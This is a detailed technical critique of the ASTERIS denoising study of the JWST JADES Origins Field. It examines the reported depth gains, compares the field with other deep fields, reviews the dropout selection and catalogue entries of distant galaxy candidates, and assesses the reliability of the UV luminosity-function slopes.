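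The exposure times that Eisenstein and colleagues list add up to about 6.9 days of observing. NIRCam records a short-wavelength and a long-wavelength filter at the same time, so the 14 filters together received twice that. F182M and F250M have 46 hours each, in 60 exposures, while F200W and F356W have only 11 hours each, in 12 exposures. Guo and colleagues discarded 27 of the 414 exposures as faulty, all from seven of the filters. If the discarded exposures were spread evenly among those seven, the loss reduced the depth by only about 0.06 magnitude.

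Guo and colleagues report that the 5σ depth improved from 30.3–30.8 magnitudes across the filters in earlier work to 30.9–31.6 with ASTERIS. Both ranges refer to circles with a radius of 0.1 arcseconds. If σ_c is the scatter of the light in such circles on empty sky and f is the fraction of a point source's light that falls inside one, the depth is

m₅ = −2.5 log₁₀[5σ_c / (f × 3631 Jy)].

Dividing by f is called an aperture correction. It makes the result account for all of the source's light, including the part outside the circle.

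The gain is 0.6 magnitude at the shallow end of the range and 0.8 at the deep end, but the second figure is probably too high. Robertson, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Earliest Galaxies in the JADES Origins Field*, measured the co-added JOF images in circles of the same size and found depths of 30.3 to 31.0, with F277W the deepest. Guo and colleagues attribute their range to Whitler, Stark and colleagues (2025), in *The z ≳ 9 galaxy UV luminosity function*, but the deepest region in that paper, which covers 12 square arcminutes, also reaches 31.0. Measured from 31.0, the gain at the deep end is also about 0.6 magnitude.

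### Why the gain is less than one magnitude

In the planted-source test, the brightness at which software finds 90% of the sources shifted by 1.0 magnitude. The depth of the JOF comes instead from the scatter of light in measuring circles on empty sky, without any source detection. A denoiser can change these two quantities by different amounts. The detection rule in the planted-source test also put the co-added image at a disadvantage, which the measuring circles avoid.

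The inputs also differed. The planted-source test used eight single exposures, but most JOF filters have many more, and ASTERIS can use those only in averaged groups. Grouping makes more pixels bypass the network. The gain also appeared to shrink when the team ran ASTERIS on all 168 GLIMPSE exposures.

Finally, the earlier depths come from other astronomers' processing of the raw data, so the difference between the two ranges isn't due to ASTERIS alone. The GLIMPSE survey shows how much processing can matter. Fujimoto, Naidu and colleagues (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, gave its depth as 30.2 to 30.5 in the wide filters. Atek, Chisholm and colleagues (2025), in *JWST's GLIMPSE*, later gave 30.7 to 30.9 for the same survey, measured in circles of the same size. Their new flat fields alone improved the depth by up to 0.5 magnitude at long wavelengths and 0.2 at short ones. *A first GLIMPSE into star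 clusters populations across cosmic time* (2026) puts the gain from better background subtraction and other changes to the standard pipeline at 0.3 magnitude in every filter.

Careful calibration can therefore yield nearly as much depth as ASTERIS added in the JOF. It also fixes flat-field errors that ASTERIS can't. Atek and colleagues found that the standard flat fields produced numerous false sources, because the same flaw fell on nearly the same patch of sky in several exposures. ASTERIS learns to keep errors of this kind. Guo and colleagues probably used the standard flat fields, since they ran the flat-field stage of the pipeline with default settings.

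The JOF is vulnerable to such errors because the dithers in its second campaign kept all the pointings within 2 arcseconds of one another. The 60 exposures in F182M share only 15 positions, with four at each. Exposures from the same position can end up in different groups, and the network would then treat a flaw they share as independent evidence of a source.

### Converting magnitudes into time and mirror size

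In *清华发布重要成果!突破天文观测深度极限*, a report for the newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, Hua (2026) compares ASTERIS's gain of one magnitude to increasing Webb's light collection by nearly an order of magnitude, and to widening its mirror from 6.4 metres to nearly 10. Deng attributes the first comparison to members of the team.

Both conversions follow from how the S/N of a faint point source depends on its flux F, the mirror's diameter D and the exposure time t:

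S/N ∝ FD²√t.

A gain of one magnitude is therefore equivalent to observing 6.3 times as long or using a mirror 1.58 times as wide. For a 6.4-metre mirror, that means a width of 10.1 metres, so "nearly 10" is a fair description.

The claim about light collection is less precise. Observing 6.3 times as long collects 6.3 times as many photons, which could loosely be called nearly an order of magnitude. But a 10-metre mirror collects only about 2.5 times as much light as a 6.4-metre one in the same time, and the rest of its advantage comes from sharper focus. The two comparisons therefore describe different hypothetical observations, one much longer and the other with a larger telescope.

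ASTERIS reduces noise in Webb's images but does not increase the light the telescope collects. In the F115W band, about one photon from a magnitude 31 source reaches Webb's mirror every ten seconds.

Astronomers had made similar conversions before ASTERIS. Illingworth, Magee and colleagues (2013), in *The HST eXtreme Deep Field XDF*, combined ten years of Hubble images and gained 0.15 to 0.25 magnitude over the original Hubble Ultra Deep Field in visible light. They equated this gain with 130 to 240 additional Hubble orbits, although part of it came from better processing. Such figures are a reasonable way to express a measured improvement if it applies to the image in question.

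For the JOF, the measured gain of 0.6 to 0.8 magnitude is equivalent to exposing for 3 to 4.4 times as long, or using a mirror 8.4 to 9.3 metres wide. These mirror sizes apply only to point sources. A wider mirror doesn't shrink the image of a large, diffuse galaxy, so it collects more background along with the signal, and the signal-to-noise ratio rises only in proportion to the mirror's diameter. Gaining a full magnitude on such a galaxy would take a 16-metre mirror.

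A larger mirror would also improve resolution, which ASTERIS can at best preserve. At 2 micrometres, diffraction limits Webb to details of about 0.065 arcseconds, while a 10-metre telescope could resolve about 0.04 arcseconds if its camera had small enough pixels. The finer resolution would help separate overlapping galaxies, which are common at these depths. The GLIMPSE catalogue contains 73,621 sources from a single NIRCam pointing, or about two per square arcsecond.

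The additional photons would improve measurements of every source, including types of galaxies that are rare or absent in the network's training data. They would also reach the telescope's spectrographs, which astronomers need to confirm a galaxy's distance. A cleaner NIRCam image can help astronomers choose which galaxies to observe with a spectrograph, but it doesn't shorten those observations.

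### How other deep fields compare

Illingworth and colleagues built the Hubble eXtreme Deep Field (XDF) from 2,963 exposures that 19 observing programmes took between 2002 and 2012. The deepest Webb surveys include GLIMPSE and NGDEEP, the Next Generation Deep Extragalactic Exploratory Public survey. The table gives their 5σ depths in magnitudes. A dash means the source gives no comparable value.

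| Image | Single filters | Filters combined | Circle diameter | Processing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubble XDF | 29.1–30.3 | 31.2 | 0.35″, no aperture correction | Co-addition | Illingworth and colleagues |
| JOF | 30.3–31.0 | 31.4 | 0.2″, corrected | Co-addition | Robertson and colleagues |
| JOF | 30.9–31.6 | – | 0.2″, corrected | ASTERIS | Guo and colleagues |
| GLIMPSE | 29.2–30.9 | – | 0.2″, corrected | Co-addition, new flat fields | Atek and colleagues |
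| NGDEEP | – | 31.6 | 0.2″, corrected | Co-addition | Robertson and colleagues |

The Hubble figures are not directly comparable with the others. They have no aperture correction, so they cover only the light inside the circle, which makes the image seem deeper than it is for whole sources. If the circle contains 70% of a source's light, for example, the correction is 0.4 magnitude, and the combined depth falls from 31.2 to 30.8. However, the circle has three times the area of the one used for Webb, so it takes in more noise, which makes the image seem shallower.

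The two combined Webb depths allow the fairest comparison, because Robertson and colleagues processed both fields in the same way. They combined all available filters beyond 2.3 micrometres, seven for the JOF and three for NGDEEP, and NGDEEP was almost 0.2 magnitude deeper. By this measure, the JOF was not Webb's deepest field before ASTERIS, although Robertson and colleagues describe it that way.

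NGDEEP's 31.6 also equals the best single-filter depth that Guo and colleagues report with ASTERIS. An image that combines filters is useful for finding galaxies, but it loses the colour differences astronomers need to estimate distances, so reaching 31.6 in a single filter is the greater achievement. Guo and colleagues also searched for sources in an image combining the denoised F277W, F356W and F444W data. That image should be deeper than any of the three alone, but they don't state its depth.

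In individual filters, GLIMPSE is the closest rival. With ordinary co-addition, it is deeper than the JOF in five of the seven wide filters they share. The JOF is deeper in F277W and F356W, despite GLIMPSE's longer observations in both. In F277W, GLIMPSE's 22 hours should have reached about 0.3 magnitude deeper than the JOF's 13 hours, but the result is 0.2 magnitude shallower. Light from the galaxy cluster in the GLIMPSE field may explain some of this, and differences in processing may explain more. A lead of a few tenths of a magnitude between two teams' measurements is therefore weak evidence for a record.

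### Longest exposure

The XDF is far ahead of the JOF in exposure time, which software cannot change. Hubble collected light for the XDF for 21.7 days in total, about three times as long as Webb spent on the JOF. The longest exposure in a single filter was 117 hours for the XDF and 46 hours for the JOF.

Exposure time is a poor guide to depth, however. The XDF is shallower than the best Webb fields because Hubble's mirror is only 2.4 metres wide. Even within the JOF, 46 hours through F250M reached magnitude 30.4, while 13 hours through F277W reached 31.0. F277W passes a much wider band of wavelengths, so it collects more light per hour.

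### Faintest intrinsic brightness

GLIMPSE reaches intrinsically fainter galaxies because it looks through a natural lens. The gravity of the galaxy cluster Abell S1063 bends the light of galaxies behind it, enlarging their images and making them brighter. If the cluster magnifies a galaxy's light by a factor μ, the galaxy appears brighter by

Δm = 2.5 log₁₀ μ.

A tenfold magnification adds 2.5 magnitudes of depth, so a survey with a depth of 30.8 can detect a galaxy that would appear at magnitude 33.3 without it. Atek and colleagues therefore give GLIMPSE an intrinsic depth beyond magnitude 33, well past the 31.6 that ASTERIS reached in the JOF.

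The difference is even clearer in absolute UV magnitude (M_UV), which measures a galaxy's own ultraviolet brightness. At redshifts of 9 to 11, the faintest GLIMPSE candidates have an M_UV of about −12. The faintest candidates that Guo and colleagues found in the JOF are near −16, which is about 40 times brighter. *Science* published the ASTERIS paper in February 2026. Two months later, *A GLIMPSE of the 99%* (2026) still described GLIMPSE as intrinsically the deepest observation of the distant universe.

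Unlike ASTERIS, a gravitational lens brings more photons to the telescope. But magnification also spreads a small patch of the distant universe over a large part of the image, which reduces the area surveyed. GLIMPSE effectively covers about 4.4 square arcminutes at redshift 6, half the area of the JOF. Estimates of a galaxy's intrinsic brightness also depend on a model of the cluster's mass. If the model overestimates the galaxy's magnification by a factor of two, the galaxy is 0.75 magnitude brighter than the catalogue indicates. The JOF has no cluster in front of it, so its brightness measurements are largely free of this uncertainty.

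The two methods can also be combined. Guo and colleagues tested ASTERIS on parts of the GLIMPSE field, and denoising the whole field could reveal galaxies fainter than either method has found alone.

### Faintest apparent magnitude

The record claim is strongest when depth is measured in apparent magnitude. After denoising, the shallowest JOF filter reaches 30.9, which matches the deepest filter in GLIMPSE, and the deepest JOF filter reaches 0.7 magnitude further. That lead is larger than most of the differences that processing alone produced in GLIMPSE. But it applies only to the near-infrared. Webb can't observe blue light, and Illingworth and colleagues expected the XDF's bluest images to remain unmatched until a new telescope could image deeply at those wavelengths.

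The claim also assumes that a 5σ detection is equally reliable before and after denoising, but a source at magnitude 31.6 in the ASTERIS image may be less likely to be real than one at the 5σ limit of a co-added image. Until someone repeats the planted-source test on the JOF exposures, the record is for the lowest measured noise rather than for the faintest sources reliably detected.

The JOF may not be the deepest field the team has denoised. In F115W, the co-added GLIMPSE image is already 0.4 magnitude deeper than the co-added JOF image. As a test, the team ran ASTERIS on a small part of the GLIMPSE field, using all 168 exposures. If the gain was similar in both fields, that test produced the team's deepest F115W image.

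## Which distant galaxies did it find, and how certain are they?

Guo and colleagues list 162 candidate galaxies in the JADES Origins Field (JOF). If the estimated redshifts are right, the light left these galaxies between about 165 and 570 million years after the Big Bang. Spectra confirm at least two of them, and astronomers already knew about both before ASTERIS. The evidence for most of the others is their brightness in 14 filters, which can suggest a great distance but may be misleading.

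### The Lyman break

Hydrogen atoms absorb ultraviolet light at a wavelength of 1215.6 ångströms (0.12156 micrometres), called the Lyman-α line. Light that leaves a galaxy at a shorter wavelength stretches as it travels, and at some point along the way it reaches 0.12156 micrometres. If it meets neutral hydrogen there, the gas absorbs it. In the first several hundred million years, neutral hydrogen filled most of the space between galaxies, so almost none of this light got through. The spectrum of a very distant galaxy therefore stops abruptly at

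λ = 0.12156 × (1 + z) micrometres.

Astronomers call this edge the Lyman break. A galaxy that is bright in filters at longer wavelengths than the break but missing at shorter wavelengths is called a dropout, named after the filter in which it disappears. The ages and distances in the table are calculated from the expansion history measured by the Planck satellite.

| Redshift | Break arrives at | Filter | Age of the universe | Light-travel time | Present distance |
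|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.22 micrometres | F115W | 540 million years | 13.2 billion years | 31 billion light-years |
| 12 | 1.58 micrometres | F150W | 370 million years | 13.4 billion years | 33 billion light-years |
| 16 | 2.07 micrometres | F200W | 240 million years | 13.5 billion years | 34 billion light-years |

F115W passes light from about 1.01 to 1.28 micrometres. At z = 9, the break removes the light from roughly three-quarters of that band, making the galaxy about 1.5 magnitudes fainter in F115W than in F150W. Beyond z = 9.6, the galaxy disappears from F115W.

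### What "13 billion light-years away" means

The figure in the news reports describes how long the light has travelled, not how far away the galaxies are now. Space kept expanding behind the light, so the early parts of its path have grown the most since it crossed them. Adding up the stretched path gives the present distance,

D = ∫₀ᶻ c dz′ / H(z′),

where c is the speed of light and H(z′) is the expansion rate at each redshift. For a galaxy at z = 9 the result is about 31 billion light-years. When the light set out, the galaxy was ten times closer, at about 3.1 billion.

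The figure of "more than 13 billion" years is correct for every candidate if it refers to the light's travel time and is calculated with Planck's cosmological values. Guo and colleagues use rounder values, an expansion rate of 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec and a matter share of 30%, which make the universe 13.5 billion years old instead of 13.8 billion. With those values, light from z = 9 has travelled for 12.9 billion years, and more than half of the candidates fall just short of 13 billion. Tsinghua University dates the galaxies to between 200 and 500 million years after the Big Bang, a range that is slightly too narrow at both ends.

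### From denoised images to a list

After finding sources in the combined long-wavelength image, the team measured each one in every filter and applied five colour and brightness rules, adapted from the earlier search by Whitler and colleagues:

- The source must be at least 1.3 magnitudes fainter in the dropout filter than in the next wide filter to the red, a factor of 3.3 in light.
- Its S/N must exceed 2 in every redder wide filter, and 5 in more than half of the redder filters, with F410M included in the count.
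- It must be undetected in every wide filter bluer than the dropout filter.
- Its colour beyond the break must not be very red. For an F115W dropout, F150W minus F277W must be less than 1 magnitude.
- The break must exceed that colour by at least 1.3 magnitudes, so that a spectrum which simply gets redder all the way along does not qualify.

For an F115W dropout, the third rule depends only on F090W, because the JOF has no bluer NIRCam image. Hubble has observed the field in visible light, but the team's model fits used only the 14 Webb filters.

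The team ran EAZY on the sources that passed. This program compares measured brightnesses with template spectra at redshifts from 0.01 to 22.5. The team kept each F115W dropout for which EAZY calculated a probability above 50% of lying at z ≥ 8. The limit was z ≥ 11 for F150W dropouts and z ≥ 15 for F200W dropouts. The team then looked at each remaining source and removed those contaminated by image flaws or bright neighbours.

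A 50% threshold is lenient. If the probabilities Pᵢ are accurate, the expected number of impostors on the list is

Σ (1 − Pᵢ),

and a source that only just qualifies adds half an impostor to the total. An average probability of 75% would mean about 40 false entries among the 162, and an average of 95% would mean eight. The published table gives each candidate's position, redshift and intrinsic brightness but not its probability, so readers cannot work out the sum.

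The redshifts in the table come from a second program, BEAGLE, which models a galaxy's stars, gas and dust. The team limited BEAGLE to redshifts above 8, 11 or 15, depending on the dropout filter. Each galaxy's redshift and error bars therefore apply only if the galaxy is that distant.

The final list has 125 F115W dropouts at z ≈ 9–12, 33 F150W dropouts at z ≈ 12–16, and four F200W dropouts at z > 16. That is about three times as many as earlier searches of the field found, and 75% are new. The faintest are near M_UV = −16. At z = 9.5, such a galaxy appears at about magnitude 31.4, close to the 5σ depth of the denoised images.

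### What lower noise changes

Lower noise helps in two ways, and Guo and colleagues illustrate each with a source from the field.

The first is a faint F115W dropout near the detection limit of the ordinary co-added image, where the limits in F090W and F115W were too weak to establish a break. In the denoised images, both limits were more than a magnitude fainter, and the redshift was well constrained.

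In a search for dropouts, the brightness limit in the filter where a galaxy disappears matters as much as the galaxy's detection in the next filter. When a source has an S/N of 1 or less in a filter, the team sets its brightness there to the 1σ noise level. To show a break of 1.3 magnitudes, the source must then be at least 3.3 times as bright as that level in the next filter. For example, if the 5σ depth in F115W were magnitude 30.5, the 1σ level would be 32.2, and the faintest galaxy that could pass would have a magnitude of about 31.0 in F150W. If the F115W image were one magnitude deeper, that limit would move to 32.0, so the search could include fainter galaxies even though they do not appear in F115W.

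By contrast, the team's other example is a candidate that ASTERIS removed. In the co-added data, this source had an S/N below 2 in F090W and a best-fitting redshift of 9.45. ASTERIS raised the S/N to 4.7, and the best fit dropped to z = 2.08. A galaxy at z = 9.45 should send no light through F090W, so a real detection there rules out the greater distance.

The confusion arises because the Balmer break, at an emitted wavelength of 0.4 micrometres, can imitate a Lyman break when the two arrive at the same wavelength, which happens when

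0.4 × (1 + z_near) ≈ 0.12156 × (1 + z_far).

For z_far = 9.45, this gives z_near ≈ 2.2, close to the team's new value. A Balmer break dims a galaxy's light at shorter wavelengths but doesn't remove it completely, so a deep enough image in a bluer filter can usually distinguish the nearer galaxy from the more distant one.

Noise can make a nearby galaxy look like a distant one by hiding its F090W light, and how often this happens depends on the galaxy's brightness. If the galaxy has a true S/N of 3 in F090W, random error will push the measured value below 2, and so let it into the sample, about one time in six. Cutting the noise by a full magnitude raises the true S/N to 7.5, and the galaxy practically never gets in. But the deeper search also picks up galaxies a magnitude fainter, whose F090W light is as uncertain as that of the brighter ones was before denoising.

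At least 65 or so of the new candidates are bright enough to fall within the range of earlier searches of the field, which reached M_UV = −17. About 120 of the table's 162 entries are new, but only 54 are fainter than that limit. Most of these 65 or so candidates are probably close to −17, where the earlier searches would have missed many galaxies. Sharper redshift estimates would account for others, and the rest may be sources that a stricter selection would reject.

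### Checking the catalogue

Entries 40044 and 14642 in the list are almost certainly the same source. They lie 0.04 arcseconds apart, the width of a single pixel, which is too close to tell two galaxies apart. Their redshifts are 12.11 and 12.12, and their absolute magnitudes differ by 0.2. Counting the source once brings the total to 161, including 32 F150W dropouts.

Two other close pairs are less clear. Entries 9259 and 35706 are 0.25 arcseconds apart, at estimated redshifts of 10.04 and 10.84, and could be two clumps of one galaxy. Entries 13333 and 13720 are 0.47 arcseconds apart but have estimated redshifts of 10.14 and 12.96. If both redshifts are right, the two line up only by chance.

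Entry 2022 is JADES-GS-z14-0, one of the most distant galaxies with a measured spectrum. Its position and brightness both match that galaxy's. The table lists its M_UV as −20.8, and no other F150W dropout on the list is brighter than −18.5. Its estimated redshift of 14.32 is slightly above the spectroscopic value of 14.18. Entry 8528 matches the position of a second confirmed galaxy, JADES-GS-z13-1-LA, and its estimated redshift of 13.05 is very close to the spectroscopic value of about 13.

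Guo and colleagues write that ASTERIS recovered every spectroscopically confirmed distant galaxy in the JOF, and they cite the paper that announced both JADES-GS-z14-0 and JADES-GS-z14-1. However, JADES-GS-z14-1 is not in the table, and the nearest object listed is 29 arcseconds away from it.

JADES-GS-z14-1 is probably missing because it lies just outside the area that the team searched. NIRCam photographs two square patches of sky at once, with a gap between them. The 162 positions fall into two such patches, separated by an empty strip about 50 arcseconds wide, and JADES-GS-z14-1 lies inside that strip. If so, its absence doesn't show whether ASTERIS would have found it.

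The gap does not explain every absence. Robertson and colleagues listed a candidate numbered 160071 at an estimated redshift of 12.38 and M_UV = −18.2, well inside one of the two patches, but no ASTERIS entry lies within 9 arcseconds of it. This is not necessarily a contradiction, because among unconfirmed candidates the team claims to have recovered only those that more than one earlier study had identified. But the source is brighter than most of the F150W dropouts that ASTERIS added, so it is worth re-examining.

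### How earlier candidates have fared

Candidates at these redshifts often drop out when they are remeasured, even without a spectrum. Hainline, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in a companion to the JADES data release by Johnson and colleagues, remeasured the fields around the JOF and its northern counterpart and selected 2,081 galaxies beyond z = 8. They then checked how many candidates from earlier papers were still on their list.

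| Earlier sample | Candidates | Selected again |
|---|---|---|
| Robertson and colleagues, JOF, z > 11 | 14 | 8 (57%) |
| Whitler and colleagues, southern field | 235 | 145 (62%) |
| Whitler and colleagues, northern field | 137 | 84 (61%) |

Hainline and colleagues required the best distant fit to have a χ², a measure of the mismatch between model and data, more than 4 lower than that of the best fit below z = 7. In EAZY, the probability of a redshift is proportional to exp(−χ²/2), so a difference of 4 corresponds to odds of about 7 to 1, or a probability near 88% if the two solutions are equally broad. Many sources failed this test only because the evidence for a great distance was too weak, so these figures do not mean that 40% of the candidates were false. In the southern field, however, 58% of the missing Whitler candidates had a new best-fitting redshift below 8.

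The comparison with Whitler and colleagues is the most relevant to ASTERIS because Guo and colleagues adapted the same selection rules. If the ASTERIS candidates passed the stricter test at the same rate as Whitler and colleagues' candidates, about 100 of the 161 would remain. The rate might be higher for ASTERIS because its images are less noisy, or lower because more of its sources lie near the limit.

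Of the six JOF candidates that dropped out, Hainline and colleagues moved only one, number 55733, to a low redshift. It now fits best at z = 3.37, but its position matches ASTERIS entry 10912, for which Guo and colleagues give z = 14.84. Robertson and colleagues had found no visible light from it in Hubble images, but the measurement errors were about as large as the source's infrared brightness, so a faint nearby galaxy could have gone undetected. Without a spectrum, it is unclear which redshift is right.

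Only 123 of the 2,081 galaxies have spectra, and most of those are bright and at redshifts below 10. The spectra show that estimated redshifts above 8 tend to be too high, partly because dense hydrogen around a galaxy absorbs some light just beyond the break and shifts the break's apparent position. This error is a fraction of a unit in redshift, as with JADES-GS-z14-0, and rarely affects whether a galaxy belongs to the early universe.

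### What spectra can test

*JADES Dark Horse*, by D'Eugenio, Nelson and colleagues (2025), provides the largest set of spectra in the field. In December 2024 they pointed Webb's near-infrared spectrograph at the JOF and opened shutters for about 850 faint galaxies at once, four to five times the usual density. The spectra overlap on the detector, but faint galaxies emit most of their detectable light in a few narrow lines, which seldom overlap. Two exposures of 9 to 10 hours, one for each wavelength range, yielded about 540 redshifts.

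The results support the use of estimated redshifts in this field. The team had chosen galaxies with estimates above 3, and only two of those with a measured redshift were below 2.5. About 3% were serious outliers. But this doesn't carry over directly to the ASTERIS candidates, because the measured redshifts run from 2.5 to 8.9, with only six at 8 or above, and the team could not get a secure redshift for more than 300 of the targets.

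The survey was also poorly suited to confirming galaxies beyond z = 9.6. It recorded wavelengths up to 5.3 micrometres, and beyond that redshift the strong line of doubly ionised oxygen at 0.5008 micrometres shifts out of range. About half of the F115W dropouts and all of the more distant candidates are beyond z = 9.6. A missing line doesn't rule out a candidate either. D'Eugenio and colleagues describe a galaxy with an estimated redshift of 9.6 and no visible lines, which they think has temporarily stopped forming stars.

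For the faintest ASTERIS candidates, even the accessible oxygen line would be hard to detect. If a galaxy at z = 9.2 and magnitude 31.4 (a flux of 1 nanojansky) has a flat spectrum, the line would need an equivalent width of about 1,700 ångströms to reach the survey's detection limit of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ erg per second per square centimetre. This means the line would contain as much light as 1,700 ångströms of the surrounding spectrum, measured at the wavelengths the galaxy emitted. D'Eugenio and colleagues call 330 ångströms routine for distant galaxies. A line of that strength would be five times too faint, and detecting it would take about 25 times as long, or some 250 hours.

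Confirming the whole list is therefore unrealistic, but the brighter candidates could be tested. Entry 8578, for example, has an estimated redshift of 14.64 and should appear near magnitude 29.7. Spectra of a few dozen new candidates between M_UV = −17.5 and −18.5 would show what fraction are misidentified at those brightnesses, although the fraction is probably higher among fainter sources.

Dust is a particular reason to check entry 8578, which lies 3.2 arcseconds from the galaxy GS-634005. Entry 7577 is even closer to that galaxy, at 1.7 arcseconds. GS-634005 had an estimated redshift of 16.8 until D'Eugenio and colleagues detected a hydrogen line that placed it at 4.29. They suspect that dust around a massive foreground galaxy at z = 3.47 had reddened its light and strengthened its Balmer break. *JADES* (2026), a study of such dust, advises caution with any dropout within about 4 arcseconds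 of a massive foreground galaxy, especially if the dropout is red and few filters have observed it. The JOF's 14 filters and the colour rule lower the risk for both ASTERIS entries but don't remove it.

GS-634005 itself is not in the ASTERIS table, and the colour rule may explain why. If a galaxy's ultraviolet spectrum follows λ^β per unit wavelength, the difference between its F277W and F444W magnitudes is about

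0.5 × (β + 2).

The 1-magnitude limit for F200W dropouts therefore excludes any galaxy with β above 0. Young galaxies with little dust have β near −2. If GS-634005 lay beyond z = 16, its β would have to be above 0.

### The four most distant candidates

The F200W dropouts have estimated redshifts of 17.08, 18.42, 18.54 and 21.04. They are the least certain candidates. If they are real, they are further away than any galaxy whose distance has been confirmed by spectroscopy.

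Guo and colleagues present two explanations for entry 10461, the candidate at z = 17.08. EAZY gives a probability of 0.9 that it lies at z ≥ 8. The alternative is a dwarf galaxy at z = 2.1 with a stellar mass of about 25 million Suns and enough dust to block all but 2% of its visible light. The Balmer break of such a galaxy would appear at 1.24 micrometres, too short a wavelength to explain a drop in brightness at 2 micrometres, so dust would have to cause most of the drop.

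So much dust would be surprising in so small a galaxy. But GS-634005 proved to be nearby, even though that also required more dust than a galaxy of its mass should contain. D'Eugenio and colleagues could explain this only by placing the dust in front of the galaxy.

The probability of 0.9 also does not account for how common each kind of galaxy is. The team gave EAZY no prior information about the number of galaxies expected at each brightness, so the figure reflects only how well the two models fit. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. If dusty dwarf galaxies that could look like this source are ten times as common as galaxies at z = 17, the odds fall to 0.9 to 1, a probability of 47%. Nobody knows the true ratio, because astronomers have measured neither population well.

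These four sources must not appear in the F200W filter, which has one of the shortest exposure times in the field. But the deeper F182M and F210M images help, because they cover nearly the same wavelengths and the model fits included them.

The ASTERIS list has 11 candidates beyond z = 14 in about 9 square arcminutes. Hainline and colleagues found 19 in 469 square arcminutes, an area that includes the JOF, and noted that the density of sources drops sharply beyond z = 15. Both counts could be right, because most of the larger area has much shallower imaging and the ASTERIS candidates, apart from JADES-GS-z14-0, are faint. The ASTERIS total therefore depends almost entirely on sources that other searches could not easily have seen.

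Spectra have so far counted against candidates beyond z = 16. GS-634005 is one example. In another, Arrabal Haro and colleagues, in a 2023 paper that the ASTERIS team cites, revised the redshift of a much brighter candidate from about 16 to 4.9. Hainline and colleagues describe a third candidate, in the northern field, with an estimated redshift of 15 to 18. Its Webb spectrum fits the greater distance and rules out several nearby alternatives, but is too noisy to settle the redshift.

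## What would so many faint galaxies say about the early universe?

If the ASTERIS candidates are real, small galaxies in the first 600 million years were more numerous than many theories predicted, and they emitted much of the ultraviolet light of the time. Guo and colleagues measured this with a UV luminosity function, the number of galaxies per unit volume at each absolute UV magnitude. They fitted it with a formula that the astronomer Paul Schechter published in 1976:

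Φ(M) = 0.4 ln(10) Φ* × 10^[−0.4(M − M*)(α + 1)] × exp(−10^[−0.4(M − M*)]).

Φ* sets the overall number of galaxies. M* is the characteristic brightness, above which galaxies quickly become rare. The faint-end slope, α, describes how fast the numbers rise toward fainter galaxies. For galaxies much fainter than M*, the exponential term is close to 1, so each magnitude fainter multiplies the count by 10^[−0.4(α + 1)].

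Guo and colleagues found a faint-end slope α of −2.45 ± 0.03 for the 125 F115W dropouts (z ≈ 9–12) and −2.28 ± 0.02 for the 33 F150W dropouts (z ≈ 12–16). At these slopes, the number of galaxies rises 3.8-fold and 3.3-fold, respectively, with each fainter magnitude, compared with 2.5-fold for a slope of −2.

At a slope of −2, galaxies one magnitude fainter are 2.5 times as numerous but each emits 2.5 times less light, so every magnitude contributes the same total light. At steeper slopes, the contribution grows with each fainter magnitude, by about 50% at −2.45 and about 30% at −2.28. If this continued to ever fainter galaxies, the sum would grow without limit, so the function must turn over somewhere, presumably where clumps of dark matter become too small to hold the gas that forms stars.

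Faint galaxies also matter for reionization, the process in which ultraviolet light split the hydrogen between galaxies into protons and electrons during roughly the universe's first billion years. Bright galaxies alone may not have produced enough of that light.

### From a list to a density

A survey finds only some of the galaxies in its volume, so astronomers divide by an effective volume instead of the full one:

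V_eff(M) = ∫ (dV/dz) C(M, z) dz.

dV/dz is the volume the survey covers per unit of redshift, and C is the completeness. Each galaxy adds 1/V_eff to the density in its brightness bin. The JOF covers about 50,000 cubic megaparsecs between z = 8.5 and 12 (a megaparsec is 3.26 million light-years), so one galaxy would add 0.00002 per cubic megaparsec at full completeness and 0.0002 at 10% completeness.

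In the faintest bins, Guo and colleagues report a mean completeness of about 10%, at M_UV = −16.1 for the F115W dropouts and −16.5 for the F150W dropouts, so each galaxy there counts roughly ten times. Any false source in those bins also counts roughly ten times, because the correction applies to every detection.

The team estimated the errors with a Monte Carlo calculation. It repeatedly drew a new redshift and brightness for every candidate from within the measurement errors and recalculated the densities, then combined their scatter with the counting error. This measures how much the bins vary but doesn't correct the bias caused by the steepness of the luminosity function. Because faint galaxies are more common, more of them scatter into a brighter bin than bright ones scatter out. If counts rise 3.8-fold per magnitude, random errors of 0.3 magnitude inflate the density by about 8%, and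 errors of 0.5 magnitude by 25%. Whitler and colleagues corrected for this by tracking both the true and the recovered brightness of every artificial galaxy, whereas the completeness in the ASTERIS formula depends on a single brightness.

### Where the artificial galaxies went in

Guo and colleagues measured completeness by adding 200,000 artificial galaxies to the JOF mosaics to test detection and using another 1.26 million to test the colour selection. Completeness reached at most about 78%, mainly because some galaxies overlapped others.

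The team does not mention running ASTERIS on these galaxies. They probably did not, because the network needs eight separate inputs and a mosaic has already combined them into one image.

Skipping that step could bias the densities in either direction. If the network erased half the real galaxies near −16, the true completeness would be 5% instead of 10%, and the true density would be twice the published one. But real galaxies also carry noise from the original exposures, and some of it survives denoising. Artificial galaxies added to a smoothed background have too little of this noise, so the test would underestimate how many very faint galaxies chance fluctuations lift into the sample, and the published density would be too high.

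Adding the galaxies before denoising would avoid both problems and take a modest amount of computing time. With 1,000 artificial galaxies spread over the field at a time, 200 runs would match the team's detection test. Each run would take about half an hour for all 14 filters on the team's four processors, so the denoising would take roughly four days.

### How certain are the slopes?

An error at the faint end changes the slope directly. If the density in one bin is wrong by a factor k relative to another bin ΔM magnitudes brighter, the slope between them shifts by

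Δα = log₁₀(k) / (0.4 ΔM).

Over two magnitudes, a factor-of-two error in the relative number of galaxies shifts the slope by 0.38. If 30% of the candidates near magnitude −16 were false but none of those near −18 were, the slope between those bins would be 0.19 too steep. The slope from a fit to several bins would change less, but still by more than the published errors of 0.03 and 0.02.

Those errors are too small even for a perfectly clean sample. For N galaxies whose magnitudes scatter by s around their mean, counting statistics alone set a minimum error of

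σ_α = 1.09 / (s√N).

With s = 1, which is generous for a sample mostly of galaxies fainter than −18, the minimum error is 0.10 for 125 galaxies and 0.19 for 33. Whitler and colleagues had 63 F150W dropouts, almost twice as many, and reported an error of about 0.3. The ASTERIS errors probably measure only how closely the curve fits the binned points.

Guo and colleagues also fixed M* at −20.32, the value from Whitler and colleagues, because their own sample has too few bright galaxies to measure it. That value has an error of almost half a magnitude. If the fit depends mainly on galaxies fainter than −18, changing M* by that much moves the slope by a few hundredths, which is as large as the slope's published error.

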